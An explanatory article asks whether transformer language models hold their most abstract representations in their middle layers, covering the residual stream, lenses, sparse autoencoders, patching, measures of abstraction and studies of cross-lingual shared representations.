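# Do transformers hold their most abstract representations in the middle layers?

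## How does a transformer get from an input token to an output token?

Large language models take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks made of dozens of similar stacked layers. Many researchers think the middle layers carry the most general form of an idea, the form shared by "raven" and the French "corbeau", and that the last layers turn the idea back into specific words.

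### One position, from bottom to top

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research tools for non-experts. Other models split text differently.

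The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This step is called embedding, and the table of vectors is a matrix, $W_E$. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Gaperon, the 32-layer model tested in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Each token position has its own vector, of the same length at every layer, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

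Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a plain sum: the original embedding plus whatever the layers so far have added. If $a^k$ and $m^k$ stand for what the two parts of layer $k$ add, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{\ell} = h^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a^k + m^k\right)$$

Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, rather than replacing it. What layer 3 added is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this, freeing space for others.

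The first part of each layer is attention, which moves information between positions using several "heads". At a given position, a head weights that position and all earlier ones by relevance, takes a weighted average of their (linearly transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the current position's stream. In "The raven spread its wings", a head at "its" might bring in information from "raven". The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes these through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the original size. An MLP can use information from other positions only after attention has moved it to the current one.

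At the top stands the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ that turns the final vector into one score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. It uses only the last position's scores to make this choice. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire text.

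### What the two ends fix

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the vector at the first layer "encodes little more than the identity of the current token". For example, "bank" starts from the same embedding whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. The final vector instead has to produce good scores for the next token after a single multiplication by $W_U$.

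Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers reduces to the product $W_U W_E$, which maps the current token directly to scores for the next one. The best such a model can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything else that a language model does has to come from the layers between $W_E$ and $W_U$.

In the same case, $W_E$ encodes the current token, "Barack", and $W_U$ has to give a high score to the next token, "Obama". So $W_U$ does not undo $W_E$, although it is called the unembedding matrix. This is true even in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for both steps, transposed for the second. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist concluded in *interpreting GPT* (2020) that the more layers the network uses on something that resembles the current token, the fewer it has left to arrive at the next one.

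These constraints are looser than they sound, though. Elhage and colleagues analysed the embedding and unembedding matrices of larger models and found that both mostly use a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for other uses. Even a vector in the last layer could in principle hold a lot of information that is irrelevant to the next token.

### What a layer can reach at earlier positions

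Attention has a limit that matters for any claim about depth. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the permitted route as

$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1}, \quad i \leq j$$

Layer 20 at the current position uses the vectors that layer 19 output at earlier positions. Those vectors include everything that layers 1 to 19 added there, because the residual stream is a sum. They include nothing from layers 20 and above, even though those layers have already run at those positions. Information from the top of the network can return to the bottom only through the output token, which carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

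Suppose a user asks which currency people spend in the country of the Colosseum. The model has to get from the Colosseum to Italy and from Italy to the euro. If "Italy" emerges only in a late layer, the model may already have passed the layers that could have taken the second step. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Biran and colleagues copied such a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the failures.

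Other designs lift the restriction. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) gives every layer access to a combination of all layers' vectors at past positions. Tirosh and colleagues instead feed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (the top 1,024 in their language models, rescaled to sum to one) back in as input, together with the chosen token. Their two-layer model could compose chains of 12 permutations of five objects, while an ordinary two-layer transformer did no better than chance at that length, even with eight times the training.

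Ordinary transformers are still subject to the limit, which gives some reason, apart from the need to output tokens, to expect widely useful content below the top layer. An idea can help later positions only if it forms below the top layer, because no attention layer reads what the top layer writes. However, this argument is about usefulness, and a useful vector could be quite concrete.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

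People can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers just by reading it. Researchers usually assume, as a working hypothesis, that the vector is a sum of meaningful directions, called features, each of which stands for one property or concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector in which features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$. The vector is then $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the features' directions. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers haven't settled on a definition of a feature. The same paper discusses three working definitions and warns against choosing one too early.

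A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with one another, since each active feature looks a little like several others. Interference is a small problem when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions no longer all at right angles. The researchers say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Still, there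 is good reason to expect the residual stream to be crowded, because halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small separate network that researchers train on vectors from one layer of the model. It rewrites each vector $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

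where $b$ is a constant offset, the $d_i$ are a large learned dictionary of directions, and the strengths $f_i$ are zero for all but a few entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Researchers then collect the texts on which an entry is active and try to name what they have in common. This can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. It cannot deliver a census of the model's features, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one tends to split a single entry into several finer ones. The reconstruction also leaves something out, and what it leaves out may matter.

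A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to predict from a layer's vectors a property the researcher has chosen, such as the language of a text or the tense of a sentence. If it succeeds on new texts, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers often train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against depth. This does not establish whether the model uses the information, and a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, because it may be encoded in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

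*PatchLens* distinguishes observational tools, which show what a model represents, from interventional tools, which show what it uses. Activation patching is interventional. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and saves the vector at one layer and position. The researcher then inserts that vector at the same place in a run on "The Louvre is in the city of" and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the vector carried information that made the answers differ. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information travels.

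Unlike probing, patching gives causal evidence. But each result is established only for the pair of prompts tested, and swapping a whole vector swaps everything in it. This is a serious limitation for studying abstraction, because the basic experiment cannot show whether a successful patch carried the idea of Rome or a push towards the token "Rome".

The logit lens needs no training at all. nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post on GPT-2. It takes the vector $h$ from any layer and treats it as if it were the last:

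$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\right)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its own unembedding. At the top layer, the formula gives the model's real output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result at a lower layer as the output that would follow if no further layer added anything. These lower-layer results were not guaranteed to make sense, but they often do. This is probably because layers add to a shared vector, so there is little reason for its coordinates to change, and because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. For example, after "GPT-3, an", the lens gave high scores to words like "enormous" and "massive" at intermediate layers of GPT-2. Researchers have since used the lens widely to track how the output token emerges in the last layers.

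nostalgebraist had expected early vectors to resemble the input, late ones the output, with a gradual flip in between. GPT-2 did something else. Immediately after the first layer the vector already looked more like the final output than like the input token. An addendum softened this, since the input token often kept a fairly high rank among the 50,257 for many layers, but the neat symmetrical picture did not survive.

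The lens misses information that does not already point towards output tokens, as an example in the same post shows. The test passage used the word "plasma" twice after the same phrase, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second occurrence. Through the lens, "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the network must have held it somewhere before those layers, but in a form that $W_U$ does not decode.

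The logit lens also gives worse readings in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that reading a layer generally requires a linear map $J$ to translate its coordinates into those of the final layer. The logit lens is the special case that assumes no translation is needed, which is reasonable in late layers but poor in early ones. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a viewer for the residual stream, lists two alternatives. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer, and the J-lens computes one from the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer. The tuned lens gives better-calibrated predictions, but on problems with unspoken intermediate steps it tends to skip to the answer. Unreadable output from the logit lens is weak evidence of abstraction, because the vector may hold a general idea or may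 only have different coordinates from the final layer.

### The argument from the two ends

The belief that the middle layers hold a transformer's most abstract representations is older than most of the evidence for it, and the simplest argument for it doesn't rely on measurements. Trenton Bricken, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, made this argument in a 2024 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Patel asked where in a model the reasoning happens and where the raw information sits. Bricken said that he had no "super crisp answer", but that the input and output map to actual tokens and the higher-level processing happens in between.

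He compared the residual stream to a boat on a river, with side streams (the attention heads and MLPs) where the boat can take on extra passengers. Patel then retold an account he got from Douglas, who had taken it from a paper. In this account, the early layers work out what the tokens mean, for instance in "ten plus five". The deeper thinking about how to solve the problem may happen in the middle layers, and the final layers convert the result back into a token.

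Bricken offered this hypothesis as little more than a way to orient readers. The architecture does tie both ends of the network to tokens, but that doesn't imply that the middle layers hold higher-level representations. A network could meet both constraints by making a rough guess at the next token in its first layer and improving it in the remaining layers, without ever forming a general idea in the middle. nostalgebraist read GPT-2 in roughly this way, as working in "predictive space" almost from the start. The argument also doesn't define "higher-level", and no experiment can count for or against it until someone says what would make one vector more abstract than another.

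## What makes one representation of a concept more abstract than another?

When researchers call a representation abstract, they may mean that it stays the same when the text is translated, that it covers a wide class of things, or that it is not closely tied to any particular token. A representation can have one of these properties without the others, so the layer that is most abstract by one standard could be unremarkable by another. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet used the word "abstract" for several of these properties at once.

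### What Anthropic found halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which should help with features that the model spreads over several of them. Both reasons apply at any depth. The only reason the researchers give for choosing the middle is that they thought it "likely to contain interesting, abstract features".

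The evidence for that expectation was thin. A few months earlier, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the same team had described features from the MLPs of an 8-layer model. They had the impression that layers 4 to 6 (relative depth 0.5 to 0.75) held the most high-level features, such as a violence detector, and that this agreed with earlier work on individual neurons. Features in the last layer often fired on single tokens and predicted plausible next tokens. However, the team had not surveyed the features carefully and had looked mainly for ones relevant to safety. Layer 4 also had a feature for the single token "him" in emotionally intense passages.

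The Sonnet study covered only one layer, so it couldn't strengthen the case that the middle layers hold the most abstract representations. Autoencoders trained a tenth or nine tenths of the way through the model might have found many of the same features.

One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones extend to similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers ran the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and each time this entry had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the entry's activation at ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify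 itself as the bridge.

Another feature responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and array overflow. Clamping the feature to a high value made the model predict an error message for code that had no error.

The same layer also contains concrete features. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features that pushed it towards "sad" rather than "happy". The two with the largest effect stood for a wish to be alone and for sadness. But the most active features also included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". Ranking features by activation therefore makes the layer look more concrete than ranking them by effect on the output.

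Later studies have followed ideas through a network or compared its layers. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced language-independent reasoning steps in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To compare layers, researchers need a number for each one, so they have to decide which property to measure.

### Invariance

A representation is invariant to a change if it stays the same when that change occurs. It can be invariant to some changes but not others. For example, the code error feature is invariant to a switch from Python to Scheme but not to a switch from code to English prose. A vector that never changed would be invariant but useless, so a good measure of abstraction must also test whether different meanings have different representations.

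One way to do this is to compare a sentence $x$ with its translation $x'$, and to subtract the similarity between $x$ and an unrelated sentence $y'$ in the language of the translation:

$$I(\ell) = \overline{\cos\left(h^{\ell}(x), h^{\ell}(x')\right)} - \overline{\cos\left(h^{\ell}(x), h^{\ell}(y')\right)}$$

The bars stand for averages over many sentences. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

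*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small, informal LessWrong study, shows why the subtraction matters. It compares texts on the same topic in different forms, such as symbols and prose, using the strengths of all SAE features. Same-topic texts had an average similarity of 0.825 in Google's Gemma 2 9B and 0.503 in GPT-2 Small, but texts on different topics also scored higher in Gemma, at 0.695 against 0.137. Subtracting the different-topic score leaves 0.13 for Gemma and 0.37 for GPT-2, so GPT-2, not Gemma, appears more invariant.

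Subtracting a baseline may not make the comparison fair either, because it removes a shared offset but doesn't correct for a compressed scale. The study argues that Gemma's gap is small because many more of its features are active in every text. In a two-dimensional projection, topic explained 52.5% of the variation in Gemma and 12.8% in GPT-2. Layers within one model may also differ in scale.

How abstract a representation appears can also depend on whether all its features are examined together or only some of them. In the same study, the full lists of feature strengths grouped texts by topic in both GPT-2 and Gemma. In Gemma, this happened only at the last of the four layers tested, all of which were past the model's halfway point. But "specialist" features, which single out one kind of text, mostly followed a text's form rather than its topic. Two versions of the same topic shared few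 specialists, with an average overlap of 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, where 1 would mean identical sets.

Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and modular arithmetic, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured data. They trained a probe to identify the concept from vectors for one form, then tested it on another. Its accuracy was between 33% and 60%, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This establishes that some information about the concept sits in the same directions whatever the form. But the vectors grouped more strongly by form than by concept throughout the network. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from numbers or names that the versions share, because a program generated all six versions of each example from one specification.

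Yuan and Su also measured how evenly each coordinate of the vector responds to the six forms. If $p_f$ is the share of a coordinate's average activation that falls on form $f$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_f p_f \log p_f$$

The entropy is highest when the coordinate is equally active in all six. But a coordinate that is always active at the same strength also has the highest entropy, though it carries no information about any concept, so the entropy means little without a test like the probe.

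### Generality

A concept is more general the more it covers. "Animal" is more general than "raven" because every raven is an animal but not every animal is a raven. This ordering is clear only when one concept contains the other. Neither "error in code" nor "Golden Gate Bridge" contains the other, so a researcher comparing them has to use a rougher measure, such as how many different texts each applies to.

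No measure of invariance can detect how general a concept is, because the vectors for "raven" and "animal" might each be the same in English and French.

It is tempting to picture a layer at which the model has "animal" but not yet, or no longer, "raven". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It builds on evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a further vector:

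$$v_{\text{corgi}} = v_{\text{dog}} + \delta_{\text{corgi}}$$

On this account, a residual stream vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". In the proposed autoencoder, which has the same structure, a top-level autoencoder detects the general concept, and a smaller one for the specific versions runs only if the general concept is active. If the account is right, one state contains both general and specific content, and it makes sense to ask how much weight each has in a given layer.

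One could measure that weight with a ratio of variances. Take vectors for many animals, many tools and many foods. Then divide the variance between the averages of these classes by the variance of the members around their own class average:

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between classes}}(\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{within classes}}(\ell)}$$

A high value means the layer mostly separates animals from tools, while a low value means differences such as those between ravens and herons take up more of the space. The value depends on which classes the researcher picks. It can also rise because a layer has lost detail about ravens, without gaining any information about animals.

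A probe for "animal" provides limited information about abstraction. Words of similar meaning tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe may well detect "animal" from the embedding of "raven" before any layer has run. Sorting words into animals and tools is also easier than telling fifty birds apart, so the two accuracies aren't comparable without correcting for the difference in difficulty.

A count of general and specific entries in a sparse autoencoder depends on the size of its dictionary, because larger dictionaries split entries into more specific ones. In the Sonnet study, a single "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Even the largest had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Concepts common in the training text were much more likely to get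 an entry. General concepts are usually more common, so a small dictionary will make almost any layer look general. A specific concept with no entry may still be represented by a combination of entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together specify New York City.

### Distance from the tokens

People also call a vector abstract when it is far from both the input token and the output token. Researchers can test its distance from the input by training a probe to recover the current token from the vector, and its distance from the output by applying a lens and comparing the resulting probabilities with the model's final ones.

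The logit lens is a poor ruler for this. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens makes up for the shift in coordinates between layers with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\right)$$

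Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. The predictions then tend to converge smoothly on that output, getting closer at each layer.

The distance to the output mostly shrinks with depth. If the distance from the input mostly grows, the smaller of the two will peak somewhere between the ends in almost any network, whatever its layers compute. The claim that the middle layers are the most abstract is then nearly true by definition. A vector of random noise would also count as highly abstract under this measure.

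The position of the peak could still be informative. It might come quite early in GPT-2, since *interpreting GPT* found that the model's vectors soon come to resemble the output.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used clustering instead of lenses. At each layer they grouped the vectors from 100,000 token positions into clusters, then had a language model judge whether the input, the next token or both best explained each cluster. The input alone best explained 93% of the clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96% in Qwen3-8B. No cluster was best explained by the next token alone, though clusters that reflected both became more common towards the last layers. These results seem to conflict with those from lenses, which can often detect the next token well before the last layer. Perhaps the prediction takes up only a small part of each vector, which a trained lens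 can find but clustering misses. The clusters also left out more than half of the positions in later layers.

A representation can be explained by the input without being close to the current token. The Sonnet study describes a feature that fires on the function name "bar" if the code above defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not if it defines "bar" to multiply them. The feature also fires when "bar" only calls another function that adds. The token "bar" by itself doesn't show whether the function performs addition.

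### Persistence and usefulness

Some information changes with every token, while some stays the same for a sentence or a page. In the John example, the feature for wanting to be alone became active at "alone" and stayed active for the rest of the text, while the feature for the word itself was active only on that word. One can measure persistence by counting the tokens a feature stays active for, or by comparing a layer's vectors at neighbouring positions with its vectors from unrelated texts. Researchers have also measured it in J-space, the sparse combinations of directions that make a model more likely to output particular tokens now or later.

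A feature can persist through a long text without being abstract, because much of what persists is superficial. Layer 7 of Anthropic's 8-layer model had features for Hebrew, Swedish and math mode in the typesetting system LaTeX. A Hebrew feature might stay active for a whole book, but it would turn off if the book were translated into another language.

A layer's usefulness is how many different tasks its vectors can be used for. Averaging probe scores over a range of tasks is one way to measure this, but the result depends on which tasks are chosen. Specht and colleagues cite a 2019 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which information about grammar was concentrated in earlier layers and tasks about meaning benefited from later ones. An average over both kinds of task could easily peak in the middle, even if the scores for no single task did. A layer with a high average may also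 still hold concrete detail, which many tasks may need. Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary, doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but fine detail could raise it as easily as general ideas could.

### Where the senses disagree

A feature for nouns is very general, since it covers thousands of words, but it is also close to the surface of the text, because the token and its immediate neighbours are usually enough to identify a noun. Whether such a feature counts as abstract greatly affects what one sees in the middle layers. In the clusters of Specht and colleagues, the share of purely syntactic concepts stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then fell as concepts that mix grammar and meaning became more common. If grammatical categories count as abstract, these models have plenty of abstraction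 near the start as well as in the middle, whereas the more interesting change comes later if only meaning counts. A language model labelled the concepts, so the percentages are probably rough.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in images, but it represents only that bridge. Sonnet also has features for particular positions in a list, which respond whether the items are numbers, letters or first names. Unlike the bridge feature, these depend on format rather than content. Calling both kinds "invariant" is correct but hides this difference, and only the bridge feature fits what people mean by an idea shared across languages.

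Generality and invariance may still tend to go together. Sonnet's features for basic code syntax transferred to some extent from Python to related languages like Java, but not to distant ones like Haskell. Templeton and colleagues guessed that more abstract features would be more likely to span many programming languages, but they had found only one concrete example, the code error feature.

### Two versions of the claim

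The claim about the middle layers should therefore be split into two versions. In the invariance version, different expressions of the same meaning have more similar representations than unrelated expressions do, and this gap grows from the first layers, peaks in the middle, and shrinks before the output. This version would be false if the gap kept growing to the last layer, or if it had already peaked after the first few.

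In the generality version of the claim, the middle layers give more weight to broad classes, relative to the differences between their members, than the layers at either end. This claim would be false if broad classes dominated from the first layer and later layers only added detail, or if the balance hardly changed with depth.

Either version could be true without the other. A model's middle layers might represent a raven the same way in English and French, including details such as its black feathers and croak, without representing "animal" any more strongly there. Another model might cluster its representations of animals most tightly in the middle layers but keep the English and French ones in separate regions. Experiments that compare a sentence with its translation can test only the invariance version, because "raven" and "corbeau" are equally general.

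## Do different languages and formats share representations in the middle layers?

Translation is the obvious test of invariance, because a sentence and its translation have the same meaning but few tokens in common. Most of the evidence for shared representations in the middle layers comes from such tests. Researchers have since extended them to program code, arithmetic and images, with more mixed results. They also disagree about whether the representations that languages share are language-neutral or essentially English.

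### Llama-2 on the way from French to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied whether Meta's open Llama-2 models use English as an intermediate step even when neither the prompt nor the answer contains any. The models' training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese portion still came to about 2.6 billion tokens.

They used three kinds of prompt. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" to "花" (flower). In the repetition task, it only had to copy a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as the name of the thing people use to play soccer and basketball. The Chinese answers were all single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the logit lens gave one probability for "花"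 and one for "flower" at every layer.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither "flower" nor "花" had noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle. The probability of "花" grew slowly and overtook it only near the end, with a spike in the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern. In the copying task, however, the Chinese word's probability rose about as early as the English word's.

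Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of the vector lies along token directions at all. If $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, their "token energy" is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\overline{\cos^2(h, u_t)}}{\overline{\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}}$$

The numerator is an average over all tokens and the denominator an average over all pairs of tokens, so a typical token's own vector scores about 100%. Together with the lens, this number divides the 80 layers of the largest model into three phases:

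| Phase | Layers | Relative depth | Logit lens | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 1–40 | up to 0.50 | almost uniform over the vocabulary | about 20% |
| Concept space | 41–70 | 0.51–0.88 | concentrated, English ahead | about 20% |
| Output space | 71–80 | 0.89–1.00 | concentrated, Chinese ahead | rises to about 30% |

The name "concept space" is an interpretation. Low token energy in layers 41 to 70 means that much of the vector points away from the token directions, including the English ones, so it probably holds more than the word "flower". The researchers concluded that the model's internal common language is concepts, with a bias towards English. But the rest of the vector could hold almost anything, and they expected it to include the target language and details of the prompt. The lens readings also can't show whether "fleur" and the German "Blume" lead to the same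 vector, or whether the later layers could use one in place of the other.

### Moving the concept without the language

Several of the same researchers studied that last question with activation patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with the 32-layer version of Llama-2. They used one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second, one layer at a time.

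When layers 0 to 11 were patched, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16 (relative depth 0.38 to 0.5), it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". Patches in later layers produced "libro", Italian for "book". So from layer 12 to about layer 16, the vector at the last position already carries the output language but not yet the concept. This order may be specific to translation. Dumas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fierro and colleagues that found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

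Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent concept and language separately, or it might store something like "the German word Buch" and apply a routine for that particular pair of languages. To decide between them, the researchers averaged the vectors for one concept over five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages. If each vector is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

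$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging a concept's vectors across prompts with different language pairs preserves the concept and blurs only the languages. If concept and language were inseparable, the model shouldn't be able to translate from this average. But when the average was inserted at the position of the word to be translated, the model gave the Chinese translation a higher probability than it did with a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement isn't just from reducing noise.

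The model could also write dictionary-style definitions from averaged vectors about as well as when prompted normally. The translation result held in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Aya 23, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

This is much stronger evidence than the lens readings, because the later layers used a vector that no single language had produced. But the model could still be working through English. If it translated the German "Buch" and the Spanish "libro" into "book" internally, averaging would help in the same way.

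The experiment also doesn't show which layer is the most invariant. The patch replaced the vectors at a starting layer and all layers above it, and it worked for any starting layer from 0 to 15. Starting later didn't work because the concept had already been copied to the last position. So the concept moves there at around half depth, but the vectors in earlier layers might have been equally shareable. The concepts were everyday ones like "book" and "lemon". Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test words like "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no ready equivalent in other languages.

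### Comparing translations layer by layer

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested the invariance version of the claim directly. At every layer, they measured how similar the last-token vectors were for 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, and for unrelated pairs. They tested the English-dominant Llama-2 and Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training languages were fairly balanced. In all four models, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, and the gap was most prominent in the middle layers.

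The invariance version predicts this pattern. Layers may differ in scale, though, so the exact shape of the curve is less reliable than its rise and fall.

The same researchers applied the logit lens to Wikipedia sentences. When the two Llama models processed Chinese, English tokens led in the intermediate layers and Chinese tokens led only at the end. When Baichuan-2 processed English, Chinese tokens led for a stretch of layers. BLOOM had no clear leading language in its intermediate layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, but its representations of translated sentences still converged in the middle. A model can therefore have a shared space that can't be decoded into any language with the logit lens.

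### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a single computation from input to output, which goes further than comparing vectors. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but uses a small number of active features to predict what the MLPs add to the residual stream, rather than to reconstruct a layer's vector. They then drew a graph of how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.

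The prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and features for antonyms together activated features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt and selected "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. The researchers divided this computation into three parts (an operation, an operand and a language) and tried to replace each one without changing the others.

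The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. They suppressed the antonym features, which sit in the middle layers at the last position, and inserted synonym features recorded from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Next, they changed the operand by replacing early features for small size, at the word "small" itself, with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Finally, they swapped the language features, which appear in the first few layers at the last position, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

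To swap the operation, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. The answer changed only at about four times normal strength. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which supports a shared mechanism. But if the features have to be that strong to change the answer, they are probably only part of what the model normally uses.

The circuits also overlapped less than their similar overall structure suggests. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker features.

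To find out whether this was typical, they took paragraphs on many topics together with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they listed the features that became active anywhere in a paragraph, $A$, and anywhere in its translation, $B$, and computed

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They compared this with the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low at both ends of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. Those pairs are the most informative because English and French share an alphabet and many words, so some of their overlap could come from spelling. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the difference is consistent with larger models sharing more.

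Different languages share only part of the middle-layer vector, which also encodes the language of the prompt. The information that a prompt is in French, for example, enters in the early layers, and the residual stream has to carry it through the middle layers to the final ones, where it determines which word the model outputs.

### Neurons that belong to one language

If languages share representations in the middle layers, components specific to one language should cluster near the first and last layers. Yuan and Su describe a 2024 study in which Tang and colleagues measured how evenly each neuron's activity is spread across languages. They found that language-specific neurons were concentrated in the bottom and top layers.

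In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did the same for features. They trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. For each feature, they counted the passages in each language that activated it and calculated the entropy of those counts, weighted by how often the feature was active. Entropy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model, showed a similar curve.

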